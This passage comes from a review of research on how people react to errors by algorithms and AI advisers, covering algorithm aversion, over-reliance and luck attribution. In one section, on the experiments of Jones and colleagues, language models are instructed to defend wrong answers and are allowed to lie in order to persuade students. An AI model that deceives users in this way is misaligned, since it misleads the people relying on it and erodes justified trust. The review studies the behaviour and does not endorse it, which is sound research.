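Renier and colleagues also held the error constant, but asked people about a story. They recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read about John, the victim of a wrong decision by either a human or an algorithm on a job application or a mortgage. Participants then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5.

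| Reaction | Algorithm erred | Human erred |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the error | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Has negative feelings about the consequences | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blames the decision maker | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Forgives the decision maker | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Holds the decision maker accountable | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Would improve the algorithm, or train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Would stop using the algorithm, or fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |
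| Thinks nothing can be done | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Would keep using the company | 2.80 | 2.83 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. The difference in acceptance was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between stopping the algorithm and firing the person was much larger, about nine tenths of a standard deviation, and looks like strong evidence that people give up on algorithms sooner.

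But many people would hesitate to fire a recruiter whose judgement they no longer trusted, because losing a job hurts the recruiter, and they wouldn't have that reason to hesitate over switching off a program. Asking whether they would keep using the company avoids this problem, and people gave almost the same answers for the recruiter and the algorithm. That question is also imperfect, because a customer might stay in the hope that the company will fix the algorithm or retrain the recruiter.

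The study also gives little support to the idea that high expectations cause the harsher reaction. Some participants read that the algorithm usually performs better than humans, and others read that it performs equally well. The first group should have been more disappointed by the error, but the two groups hardly differed in acceptance (p = 0.52) or negative feelings (p = 0.90).

People blamed the algorithm less than the human even though they were more willing to stop using it. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found a similar leniency in marketing, where consumers forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. The paper's explanation is that consumers see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible. Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed more human, used machine learning, or did subjective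 or interactive work. However, they were forgiving the brand, and a person can excuse a bank for a software error but never trust the software again. Whether people are harsher on algorithms can therefore depend on which response is measured, even within the same study.

### What people expect of the alternative

Two experiments at MIT suggest why the label sometimes seems to matter. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a 2022 summary of the experiments, describes people choosing between an AI and a human forecaster in a statistical prediction task. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its errors became smaller or as the human's errors became larger. People turned away from an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected it to.

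Suppose a commuter expects a navigation app's estimate to be five minutes off, and it is 12 minutes off. The app did worse than expected, but the commuter has a reason to switch to a taxi driver's guess only if they think that guess would have been closer. That is the case if they think it would have been ten minutes off, but if they think it would have been 15 minutes off, the app is still the better source.

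This fits the view that people go by results, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that disappointment alone makes them abandon an algorithm. It also shows that people could still be biased if they think too highly of human forecasters, because they would then abandon a better algorithm while applying the same standard to both. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants badly overestimated how well humans forecast, though they also overestimated the model.

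In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked more directly whether people would go back to a source that had misled them. They recruited 366 people through social media and kept 212, with an average age of 27. Each participant imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, with advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every story ended badly, with half of the participants reading that they had followed wrong advice and the other half that they had rejected correct advice. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would take that source's advice next time.

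After following wrong advice, people rated their willingness to return to the algorithm at 1.86 and to the expert at 2.04, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). After rejecting advice that turned out to be right, they gave ratings of 3.56 and 3.95, a significant difference (p = 0.007). So people preferred the expert in general, and there is no sign that the algorithm's error caused this preference. The gap was wider when the advice had been right, although that could easily be due to chance.

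The study is too small to show that the gap after an error is zero. Given the published standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from the expert leading by almost half a point to the algorithm leading by a tenth of a point. Stachowicz and Idzikowska also did not ask people before the bad outcome how willing they were to use each source, so they could not measure any drop in willingness.

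People's willingness to return to an adviser depended far more on whether the advice was right than on whether it came from an expert or an algorithm. Willingness averaged 3.75 after right advice and 1.95 after wrong advice, a difference of 1.8 points, while the difference between expert and algorithm was 0.29. Part of the 1.8-point difference may come from whether people had followed the advice, because everyone in the study either rejected right advice or followed wrong advice.

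The feelings people reported don't suggest a special reaction to algorithms either. Stachowicz and Idzikowska predicted that wrong advice would cause more disappointment when it came from an algorithm than from an expert. Average disappointment was slightly higher for the expert (3.71 against 3.47), but the difference was not significant, and the scale was unreliable in this sample.

### Why the experiments disagree

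Noise in investment returns may have made the investors whom Germann and Merkle studied react more alike to losses by human and algorithmic fund managers, because both had records of ups and downs in which no single loss stood out. If good managers have losing months almost as often as poor ones, investors who understood this would react little to a single loss by either kind of manager, and an experimenter would see no difference. But these investors mistook luck for skill, so this does not explain their similar reactions.

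People don't reliably treat humans and algorithms equally in financial decisions. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022), clients handed their investments to algorithms more often than to finance professionals. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, by contrast, found the strongest preference for the human in their story about shares, where people rated their willingness to return at 3.32 for the expert and 2.69 for the algorithm. For airline tickets, the ratings were 2.88 and 2.77.

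Real money doesn't explain the conflict either. Participants had money at stake in Germann and Merkle's experiment, but they also did in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment and the 2015 studies, which found the opposite. The prospect of losing money may even make people less willing to use algorithms. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that when a decision carried a risk of loss, people were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert.

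Whether people are comparing the algorithm with someone else or with themselves matters more. Germann and Merkle's investors chose between two outside managers, while most participants in the 2015 studies chose between a model and their own judgement. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, 2021) used a financial task in which people could follow an algorithm that was right 70% of the time or make their own share-price forecasts, which were usually much worse. Participants showed aversion to the algorithm, although this declined over 40 rounds. Attachment to one's own judgement could therefore account for much of the difference between the 2015 results and Germann and Merkle's.

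Self-regard cannot account for Prahl and Van Swol's result. Everyone in their experiment weighed advice against their own estimate, whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm, so self-regard should have affected both groups equally. Dietvorst and colleagues also found a drop in reliance on the algorithm in the one study where the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

Results are mixed both in studies with real incentives and in studies with imagined choices, so the use of imagined choices does not explain the disagreement. With real incentives, Prahl and Van Swol found a larger reaction to the computer's error, while Germann and Merkle did not. With imagined scenarios, Renier and colleagues found harsher reactions to the algorithm, while Stachowicz and Idzikowska found no clear difference. Imagined choices do make the size of an effect hard to trust, because participants face no consequences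 for saying that a company should stop using a program.

The pattern of errors is a more promising explanation. Prahl and Van Swol's participants saw five good pieces of advice and then a very bad one, which could look like a breakdown, whereas investors regularly see returns rise and fall. People may treat humans and algorithms alike when errors are routine, and differently when an error suggests that something is wrong with the source. No experiment described here varied only the pattern of errors.

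An experimenter could do so by repeating Prahl and Van Swol's task with two descriptions of the same numbers. Everyone would get the numbers from either a human or a computer, but half would read that they are lengths of hospital operations and half that they are returns on a fund. If people excuse an algorithm's error because they expect returns to be noisy, reliance on the computer should fall more than reliance on the human only in the hospital version. Repeating both versions with a second outside adviser in place of the person's own estimate would test whether the alternative to the first adviser matters. Participants would need to state their beliefs before and after the error, and some should see no error, so that the experimenter can distinguish a reaction to the mistake from a drift over time.

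Such a study would need roughly 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the contrast between versions if the label made a difference of 0.35 standard deviations in one and none in the other. The 0.35 figure is about the size of the acceptance gap in Renier and colleagues' data.

Birk and Laudi (2024), in *Investor Confidence in Robo Advice*, registered a plan for part of this test. They proposed to collect share recommendations from advisers at a German bank, match them with equivalent recommendations from an algorithm, and give each participant a recommendation from only one of the two sources. Each share would have a fixed chance of rising 6% in a period and would otherwise fall 5%. Participants would follow one share for ten periods and rate how good they thought the share was after each price change, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with the correct Bayesian ones.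 Some would then have a chance to switch advisers. The experiment would test whether investors over-correct more for an algorithm than for a human with the same record. But with as few as 50 people per group, it could reliably detect only a gap of more than half a standard deviation.

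## The view that people keep following an AI that has been wrong

Some researchers worry more about people who stay with a bad algorithm than about people who abandon a good one. They think people seldom find out that an AI was wrong and, when they do, usually reduce their reliance on it too little. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, for example, participants' beliefs moved only about half as far as the results warranted.

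The view combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that people keep following an AI when they don't know it was wrong, and the other is that they keep following it after they find out. People who never learn the outcome have no error to react to, so they can't be said to correct too little for it, and it may be reasonable for them to keep following the AI.

### Outcomes that arrive late, unclear or never

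In most experiments on this subject, participants learn the correct answer within seconds. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that it may take years to find out whether an algorithm for college admissions, long-term investment or matchmaking was right. Sometimes the decision itself prevents people from seeing the outcome. A college cannot see how a rejected applicant would have done there, so an admissions officer who follows the algorithm will learn about some of the weak students it recommended but not about the strong ones it rejected.

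People can also learn the outcome and still not know whether the advice was good. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give job applications and business decisions as examples, since their outcomes depend on much besides the advice. A person who rewrites a CV as a chatbot suggests and doesn't get the job cannot easily tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Some questions, such as historical or political disputes, may never have an agreed answer.

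Developers can publish an AI's overall accuracy, but He, Bharos and Gadiraju warn that accuracy on one set of data doesn't reliably predict accuracy on cases unlike those in the set. For example, a driver who knows that an app is right on 80% of ordinary trips doesn't know how often it is right in snow.

### An assistant that was wrong every time

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance on a language model changes as its track record builds up. In Experiment 1, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions were counterintuitive. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down (it goes down) when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. On average, students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

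Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. On the fifth question, the model argued against the student's original answer in every group, and it was right for about half of the students.

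On that last question, 95% of students switched to the model's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues put the chance level at about 40%, because students who are unsure often change their answer anyway. Students relied less on a model that had been wrong, but they followed even the one that had always been wrong more often than chance.

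### Why the last question exaggerates the problem

The 61% is high partly because the researchers chose a last question that students were unsure about, and people are easier to persuade when they don't know the answer, whatever they think of the persuader. The researchers picked the first four questions from those that students answered most confidently, and the fifth from those they answered least confidently. Average confidence was 91% on the first four and 21% on the fifth.

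The first four questions show more clearly that students were learning to resist the model. When the always-wrong model disagreed with them, 56% switched to its answer on the first question and 35% on the fourth. A change in difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall, because students were very confident about all of these questions and saw them in random order. The questions behind the 35% and the 61% were probably not comparable, since otherwise the figures would suggest that students regained their trust immediately after a fourth error.

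The size of that fall is uncertain because only about 18 students contributed to each percentage. The model may also have argued less well as the session went on. Across all the experiments, language models defending a false answer abandoned it in 1.9% of conversations on the first question and 13.3% on the fifth, despite instructions never to do so. But when the researchers ran the same procedure without showing the correct answers, the model's success did not fall over the session, so learning from feedback is the more likely explanation.

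People who learn from an AI's errors may still correct too little. On the fourth question, 35% of students switched, far more than the chance level, which was only about 5% because the students were so confident. But they had some reason to doubt themselves as well as the model. The researchers had chosen four questions that each student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, so by the end of the fourth question every student had seen two of their own most confident answers turn out wrong.

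The 61% also doesn't prove that students updated too little. On the researchers' scale, 0% confidence means a toss-up between the two answers, so 21% confidence corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. Suppose a student initially believes that the model is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on ten past observations. After four errors, the belief should fall to 8/14, or 57%, leaving the student with little reason to prefer the model's answer or their own. If the initial belief were based on only four observations, it should fall to 40%, and the student should ignore the model or even choose the opposite answer. Jones and colleagues did not ask students how accurate they expected the model to be, so we can't tell from the data which of these students was typical.

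### What changes when nobody shows the answers

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. Because Experiments 1 and 2 were run at different times, students could not be randomly assigned between them, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made the last question much harder for the model, which had to persuade students to abandon the correct answer they were most confident about. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint about which answer was correct. Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers.

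| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown | Switched on last question: adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | About 40% |
| 2: model, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | About 39% |
| 3: model, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | About 3% |
| 3: model, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% | About 3% |
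| 3: model, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% | About 3% |
| 3: model, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% | About 3% |
| 4: model, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | About 5% |
| 4: human, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested | About 5% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference to how readily students followed it. In Experiment 2, they followed a model equally readily whether it had been wrong four times or right four times. In Experiment 3, they followed the always-wrong model slightly more often than the always-right one, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of up to about ten percentage points for the always-right model.

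When students received feedback, the model's record strongly affected whether it persuaded them. In Experiment 3, the model persuaded 67% of students after a perfect record and 21% after four errors, and the 21% was not reliably above chance (p = 0.067). This is the best evidence against the idea that people will follow an AI whatever it does, because students who knew the subject, or thought they did, mostly stopped relying on the model after seeing it fail four times.

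In Experiment 2, students without feedback could sometimes tell that the model's argument was bad. When the model disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. The gap was present on the first question, before the model had any record, so it must have come from the content of its responses. But noticing bad arguments did not make the students warier of the model on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

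Students' ratings after the experiment reflected the model's errors slightly better than their choices had. In Experiment 2, students rated how often the model had said something wrong at 3.0 out of 7 for the always-right model and 4.0 for the always-wrong one. In Experiment 1, students followed the always-wrong model 61% of the time, but then rated their willingness to follow it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

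### Whether people trust the source or believe the argument

A student who switches after a conversation may trust the model or may find its explanation convincing. The hints in Experiment 3 help separate the two because they contained no explanation. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations, so the content of the conversations accounted for much of the model's influence.

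Yet the model's record also affected whether students followed its hints. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. In relative terms, that drop is about as steep as the one for conversations. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning how well the model's answer predicted the truth, much as they might learn whether a warning light is reliable. They also infer that conversation made the model more persuasive without adding a special kind of trust. The evidence isn't conclusive. When the researchers measured changes in confidence instead of changed answers, the record had about twice as much effect in conversations as with hints, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049).

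This complicates the claim that people correct too little. Someone can rightly have a low opinion of a source and still accept one of its arguments. That is sensible if they can check the argument, but the students mostly couldn't. In Experiment 1, their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

### Comparing the model with human advisers

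Experiment 4 included 386 adults recruited online, some of whom served as advisers. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Across all five questions, the language model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

The record affected people's reliance on the model much more than their reliance on humans. On the last question, 90% of people followed a model that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger drop for the model fits the over-correction view, but people still followed a model with a mixed record at least as often as a human with a perfect one.

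The experiment doesn't settle whether people hold humans and algorithms to the same standard, because the two kinds of adviser argued differently. The model's typical message was four times as long as a human's. When defending a true answer, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. A person who hears a bad explanation for a right answer may reasonably give the adviser little credit for being right. The researchers also did not tell people which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI.

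A good record may build some trust in a language model, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The model persuaded 83% of people on the first question, which left little room for improvement, and the rise to 90% after a perfect record was not significant. That comparison is skewed against finding a gain, because in the always-right group the model defended a true answer on every first question but on only about half of the last ones. A fairer comparison, using first questions from the group in which the model was right half the time, shows a rise from 74% to 90% after a perfect record (p = 0.041). The evidence weakened when the researchers included all the first questions and adjusted for whether the answer was true (p = 0.098).

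### Telling a mistake from a deliberate attempt to mislead

The always-wrong model in Experiment 1 was following instructions to defend the wrong answer. Students noticed that it was usually wrong, but when asked why, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

What a person should do next depends on why the model was wrong. If the model doesn't know the answer to a two-choice question, its answer is about as accurate as a coin toss, and the person should ignore it. If it always defends the wrong answer, the person should choose the other one. A model that is trying to mislead may also give good advice until the stakes are high, so a short record of correct answers would be less reassuring.

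It is hard to blame the students for not knowing. A source that guesses at random will get all four two-choice questions wrong one time in 16, and a source that shares most people's mistaken intuitions could easily miss all four when the questions are this misleading. The researchers had warned students that the advisor might not always be correct, but had not told them that someone else was choosing its answers.

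These experiments are also an extreme test. The researchers did not pay for correct answers, each session contained only five conversations, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were trying to persuade people of answers they had not chosen. A model that makes an honest mistake in everyday use may argue for it less skilfully, but its users will have seen it be right many times.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

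People who don't see outcomes can use their own knowledge to decide how much to rely on an AI. If a model's predictions match their own where they feel sure, they may conclude that it is also right where they feel unsure. Lu and Yin tested this in 2021, before conversational AI was common, with a model that predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again.

In their first experiment, 301 online workers made 20 predictions of a kind that most people feel confident about, and saw the model's prediction each time. The researchers varied how often the model agreed with most people's answers across three groups (40%, 70% or 100% of cases), but kept its accuracy at 70%. Nobody saw any outcomes. Everyone then made ten predictions of a kind that people feel unsure about, and the model gave all three groups the same advice.

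Workers the model had agreed with most were more likely to switch to its prediction on later cases than those it had agreed with least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it more accurate, although it was not. Most people were confidently wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the model that always agreed with them made the same six mistakes. Judging the model by agreement led people to favour one that shared their errors over one that could have corrected them.

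This helps explain why the students in Experiment 2 didn't react to the always-wrong model. On the first four questions, each student had two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong, so the always-right and always-wrong models each agreed with the student twice. Anyone judging by agreement would have found them equally good. Jones and colleagues designed the experiment this way to rule out agreement as a clue. In a field where people's confident answers are mostly right, an always-wrong AI would contradict them far more often, and people might well notice its errors without feedback.

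How often a model agreed with people affected their reliance on it much less once they had some information about its accuracy. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 workers saw the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases, but did not learn which predictions had been wrong. They then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. This result concerns reliance and does not establish whether such information also improves the joint decisions of people and AI.

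In their third experiment, Lu and Yin found that people also take their own competence into account. When workers had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, confident disagreements made them rely on it less. When they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about, confident disagreements did not clearly change their reliance, perhaps because those workers also thought less of their own accuracy. This result is less certain than the first two because Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants to keep the level of agreement similar across groups.

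More recent evidence suggests that a single disagreement with an AI does little to change how reliable people think it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate how likely each person was to be over 21. After each estimate, an AI assistant predicted whether the person was over 21, and people could revise their answer before moving on to the next face. The AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for people's first answers.

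People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted their most confident beliefs. Those who had put the chance that a face belonged to someone over 21 at 10% or less raised it by an average of 29 percentage points when the AI disagreed, compared with about eight points for those who had put it just below 50%. But they did not seem to revise their opinion of the AI. After advice that looked wrong to them, they followed the AI on the next face almost as much as usual, and the way they updated their estimates did not change over the session.

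This doesn't contradict Lu and Yin, who compared people after 20 cases with very different levels of agreement. Many changes in reliance, each too small to detect, could add up to the difference they found. Continuing to trust the AI was also reasonable here, since it was better at the task than nearly all the participants.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Feedback can mislead people about an AI if the AI's predictions affect the outcomes. Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction fixes the contents before the participant chooses,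 but the participant sees the prediction only afterward.

Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more, whatever the AI has predicted. But someone who believes the AI can predict their choice may take only Box B, expecting to find $3 in it. In an earlier study in the same paper, 15.3% of people took only Box B when a random generator filled it, compared with more than 40% when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, although no AI was making predictions.

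The 201 people in Study 4 made this choice five times. For one group, the "AI" always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other, it always predicted that they would take both. After each round, participants saw the prediction, their choice and their winnings. Before seeing these results, they estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly.

In the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds to 30.6%. Naito and Shirado note that this is still twice the 15.3% in the random condition, and conclude that AI predictions continue to influence people even after five failures in a row. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The prediction was right whenever a person took both boxes, so only people who took just Box B in every round saw it fail five times, and the fifth failure came after their last choice.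 The 15.3% also comes from people who made the choice once, so it doesn't show what people would do after several rounds with a random generator.

Over the five rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, averaged over both groups. Its predictions never changed, so people must have changed their choices to match them, even though their average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a prediction that brings about what it predicts.

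Although the average was stable, the two groups moved in opposite directions. The paper's regression estimates imply that belief in the AI rose from about 56% to 60% in the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, and fell from about 59% to 54% in the group where its accuracy stayed near one half. People in each group adjusted their beliefs slightly towards what they saw.

People also don't have to believe in the AI for its prediction to come true. When the AI predicts that a person will take both boxes, Box B is empty, so a person who takes only Box B wins nothing and would have won a dollar by taking both. After a round or two of this, the obvious response is to take both boxes, which makes the prediction correct. An experimenter could test whether the prediction influences people apart from the money by filling Box B at random and showing the AI's prediction only after each choice.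 If people still drifted towards the choice the AI kept predicting, their winnings could not be the reason.

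## The view that people put errors down to luck, or should

A person who blames an algorithm's error on luck has no reason to rely on the algorithm less. Experiments can show whether people blame luck, but whether they should depends on how much of the error a better forecaster could have avoided. People have good reason to blame luck more often in noisy domains, where even the best forecaster is frequently wrong, but there is much less evidence that they do.

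### Accepting some error to make less

Hillel Einhorn argued for tolerating error in a 1986 article on the dispute between clinicians, who judge each case themselves, and statisticians, who use a formula. Clinicians look for causes and care more about diagnosis and treatment than about prediction, so they tend to think a better understanding of the case would have prevented an error. Statisticians accept that some error is inevitable, and Einhorn argued that they make less error as a result.

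One of his illustrations came from probability learning, in which people guess a series of random events. Suppose a red light comes on 70% of the time and a green light 30%, in random order. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, but has to accept being wrong the other 30%. Someone who hopes to get every guess right has to guess green sometimes. If they guess red 70% of the time and green 30%, they will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Following a good algorithm in a noisy domain is like always guessing red, because some errors are certain and trying to avoid them produces more.

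Einhorn's other illustration was a formula that gives every factor the same weight. *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding up a candidate's test score, grade and interview rating. Nobody believes the three matter equally, so the formula is sure to be a little wrong. But it applies the same weights to every candidate, while an interviewer's weights shift from one candidate to the next. Neumann and colleagues say this inconsistency explains why formulas predict better than people do.

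Einhorn described both approaches as gambles. Clinicians risk believing in patterns that don't exist and in control they don't have, while statisticians, who accept error, risk missing a pattern they could have used. For example, a driver who puts every late arrival down to traffic may never notice that the app's estimates are ten minutes too short whenever it rains.

In their follow-up on adjustable forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues read the same article by Einhorn as proposing that people avoid algorithms because they believe algorithms must err, whereas humans could be perfect. Someone with this belief would see an algorithm's error as permanent and a human's as avoidable. The belief doesn't seem to be universal, since participants in the 2015 airline study thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

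### How feedback and rewards draw people away from a good rule

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a rule for making predictions and studied what made them use it. According to Neumann and colleagues, the researchers simulated the data so that any information the rule left out was random. The rule's errors were therefore due to chance, and people who departed from it could expect to do worse.

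Outcome feedback made people less consistent, and therefore less accurate. The light example shows how this can happen. If a rule is right 70% of the time, only about 3% of people will see no misses over ten cases. The rest have at least one occasion to wonder whether a different approach would have worked, a temptation people don't face if they never see the outcomes.

Participants who were rewarded for accuracy made less accurate predictions than those who were not, even when they knew that the rule was better than human judgement. Neumann and colleagues explain that incentives make people try harder, which in this task means switching strategies or adding their own judgement to the rule's prediction. However, people who had learned that the rule outperformed human judgement used it more than people who had learned that it was worse or about as good.

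The effect of rewards may not be general. Neumann and colleagues ran their own experiment with real data and found that incentives slightly increased people's use of a decision rule. In *Learning to make decisions*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1989) offer one reason for mixed results: incentives help in tasks with light penalties for errors and hinder in tasks with heavy ones. They also point out that feedback often mixes information about how the task works with information about how well the person is doing at it. After a wrong prediction, a person who sees only the outcome cannot tell whether the rule is poor or nobody could have predicted the case.

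The experiment by Arkes and colleagues is good evidence that people fail to put errors down to luck even when luck fully explains them. It is weaker evidence about what people should do outside the laboratory, where a doctor or an admissions officer sometimes knows something relevant that the formula leaves out and can be right to override it. Neumann and colleagues argue that such cases exist but that people predicting human performance cannot reliably identify them.

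### Whether an AI's record looks like skill or chance

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested more directly whether people see an AI's results as luck. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One of these decisions, picked at random, earned them a bonus if it was correct.

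Every group saw the same sequences but read a different description of where they came from. One group read that an AI model had made a series of stock-market predictions, some right and some wrong. Another read that a person had made them. A third read that the sequences were rolls of a die, with a success whenever the roll beat a certain number. The AI models were ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which were given a stock's rises and falls over five days and predicted the sixth.

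The researchers compared each sequence with its mirror image, in which successes and failures were swapped. For instance, they compared a sequence of six successes and two failures with a sequence of two successes and six failures. People were more likely to count on the next outcome when the sequence contained mostly successes, by 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for the AI and 30 for dice.

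People reacted to the AI's hits and misses almost as strongly as they did to a human's. If they had put the AI's results down to chance, they should have reacted as they did to dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with something like the skill of a human forecaster but not quite as much agency.

It is less certain that people react differently to the AI and the human. The five-point gap was not significant in a comparison of each person's average reaction (p = 0.19), but it was highly significant in a regression that used all 19,440 decisions (p < 0.001). The regression allowed people to differ only in their general optimism, not in how strongly they responded to past success, which may have made the gap look more certain than it was. It also suggests that after mostly failures, people were slightly more willing to count on the AI than on the human, which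 is the opposite of what the over-correction view would predict.

Herold and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether people's reactions were correct. A rough calculation suggests that people misjudged the roles of luck and skill. The dice group knew that the number to beat stayed the same throughout a sequence, but not what it was. The record of the dice was therefore quite informative: if every number from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of another success, and two successes in eight imply about 30%.

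Stock predictions are far noisier. Suppose that good forecasters are right 55% of the time and poor ones 50%, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be either. A forecaster who has been right six times out of eight then has a 52.9% chance of being right next time, and one who has been right twice out of eight has a 52.0% chance. On these assumptions, the record should have changed people's expectations by about one percentage point for the forecasters and 40 for the dice. Yet people reacted about twice as strongly to the forecasters as to the dice. The investors who mistook luck for skill in Germann and Merkle's experiment made a similar error.

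An analysis by Herold and colleagues fits this interpretation. People who scored above the median on a measure of reasoning ability reacted to the dice much as they did to the forecasters, which is closer to what the calculation recommends. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive.

They also tested whether the order of the results mattered, by comparing sequences in which the successes came late with the same sequences in reverse. Order should make no difference for a die with a fixed number to beat, but people were about 14 points less likely to count on another success when the successes had come late. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of successes makes a failure due. Someone who thought of an AI this way would expect it to do better after a run of errors, and might forgive the errors for that bad reason. There was little sign of this,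 because late successes made almost no difference on average to how people reacted to either the AI or the human.

### Why a sure small error can feel worse than a gamble

People may also reject a good algorithm in a noisy domain because each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed this "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error" in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

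This can lead someone to choose a worse forecaster. Suppose the loss a person feels is the square root of the error. An algorithm is always off by 10, while a human is equally likely to be exactly right or off by 25.

| How the person counts errors | Average loss from the algorithm | Average loss from the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the error | 3.16 | 2.5 | Human |
| Size of the error | 10 | 12.5 | Algorithm |
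| Square of the error | 100 | 312.5 | Algorithm |

The human's average error is 25% larger than the algorithm's, but the person prefers the human because half of the human's forecasts are perfect. The person would like the human and the algorithm equally if the human's bad forecasts were off by 40, which would make the human's average error twice the algorithm's. If felt loss is the error raised to some power, the person prefers the human in this example whenever the power is below about 0.76.

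The same idea explains why noise makes people less likely to choose the better forecaster. Suppose that in a predictable domain the algorithm is exactly right and the human is off by 9. If the felt loss is the square root of the error, the algorithm's advantage is 3. In a noisier domain, the algorithm is off by 16 and the human by 25. Their errors still differ by 9, but the felt losses are 4 and 5, so the algorithm's advantage is only 1. A slight preference for one's own judgement could outweigh an advantage of 1 but not of 3.

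Dietvorst and Bharti tested the proposal in nine studies with 4,820 participants in total. By Chicago Booth's account of the studies, people in one experiment said how much they would pay to upgrade to a different forecasting model. They offered more for a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than for others with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other studies, people chose between two models that were equally accurate on average, and they preferred the one that was more often right or nearly right, although it also missed badly more often.

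The researchers also gave people tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty increased, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, and people became more likely to choose their own. They did this even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they cared more about which forecaster they thought had the better chance of being perfect.

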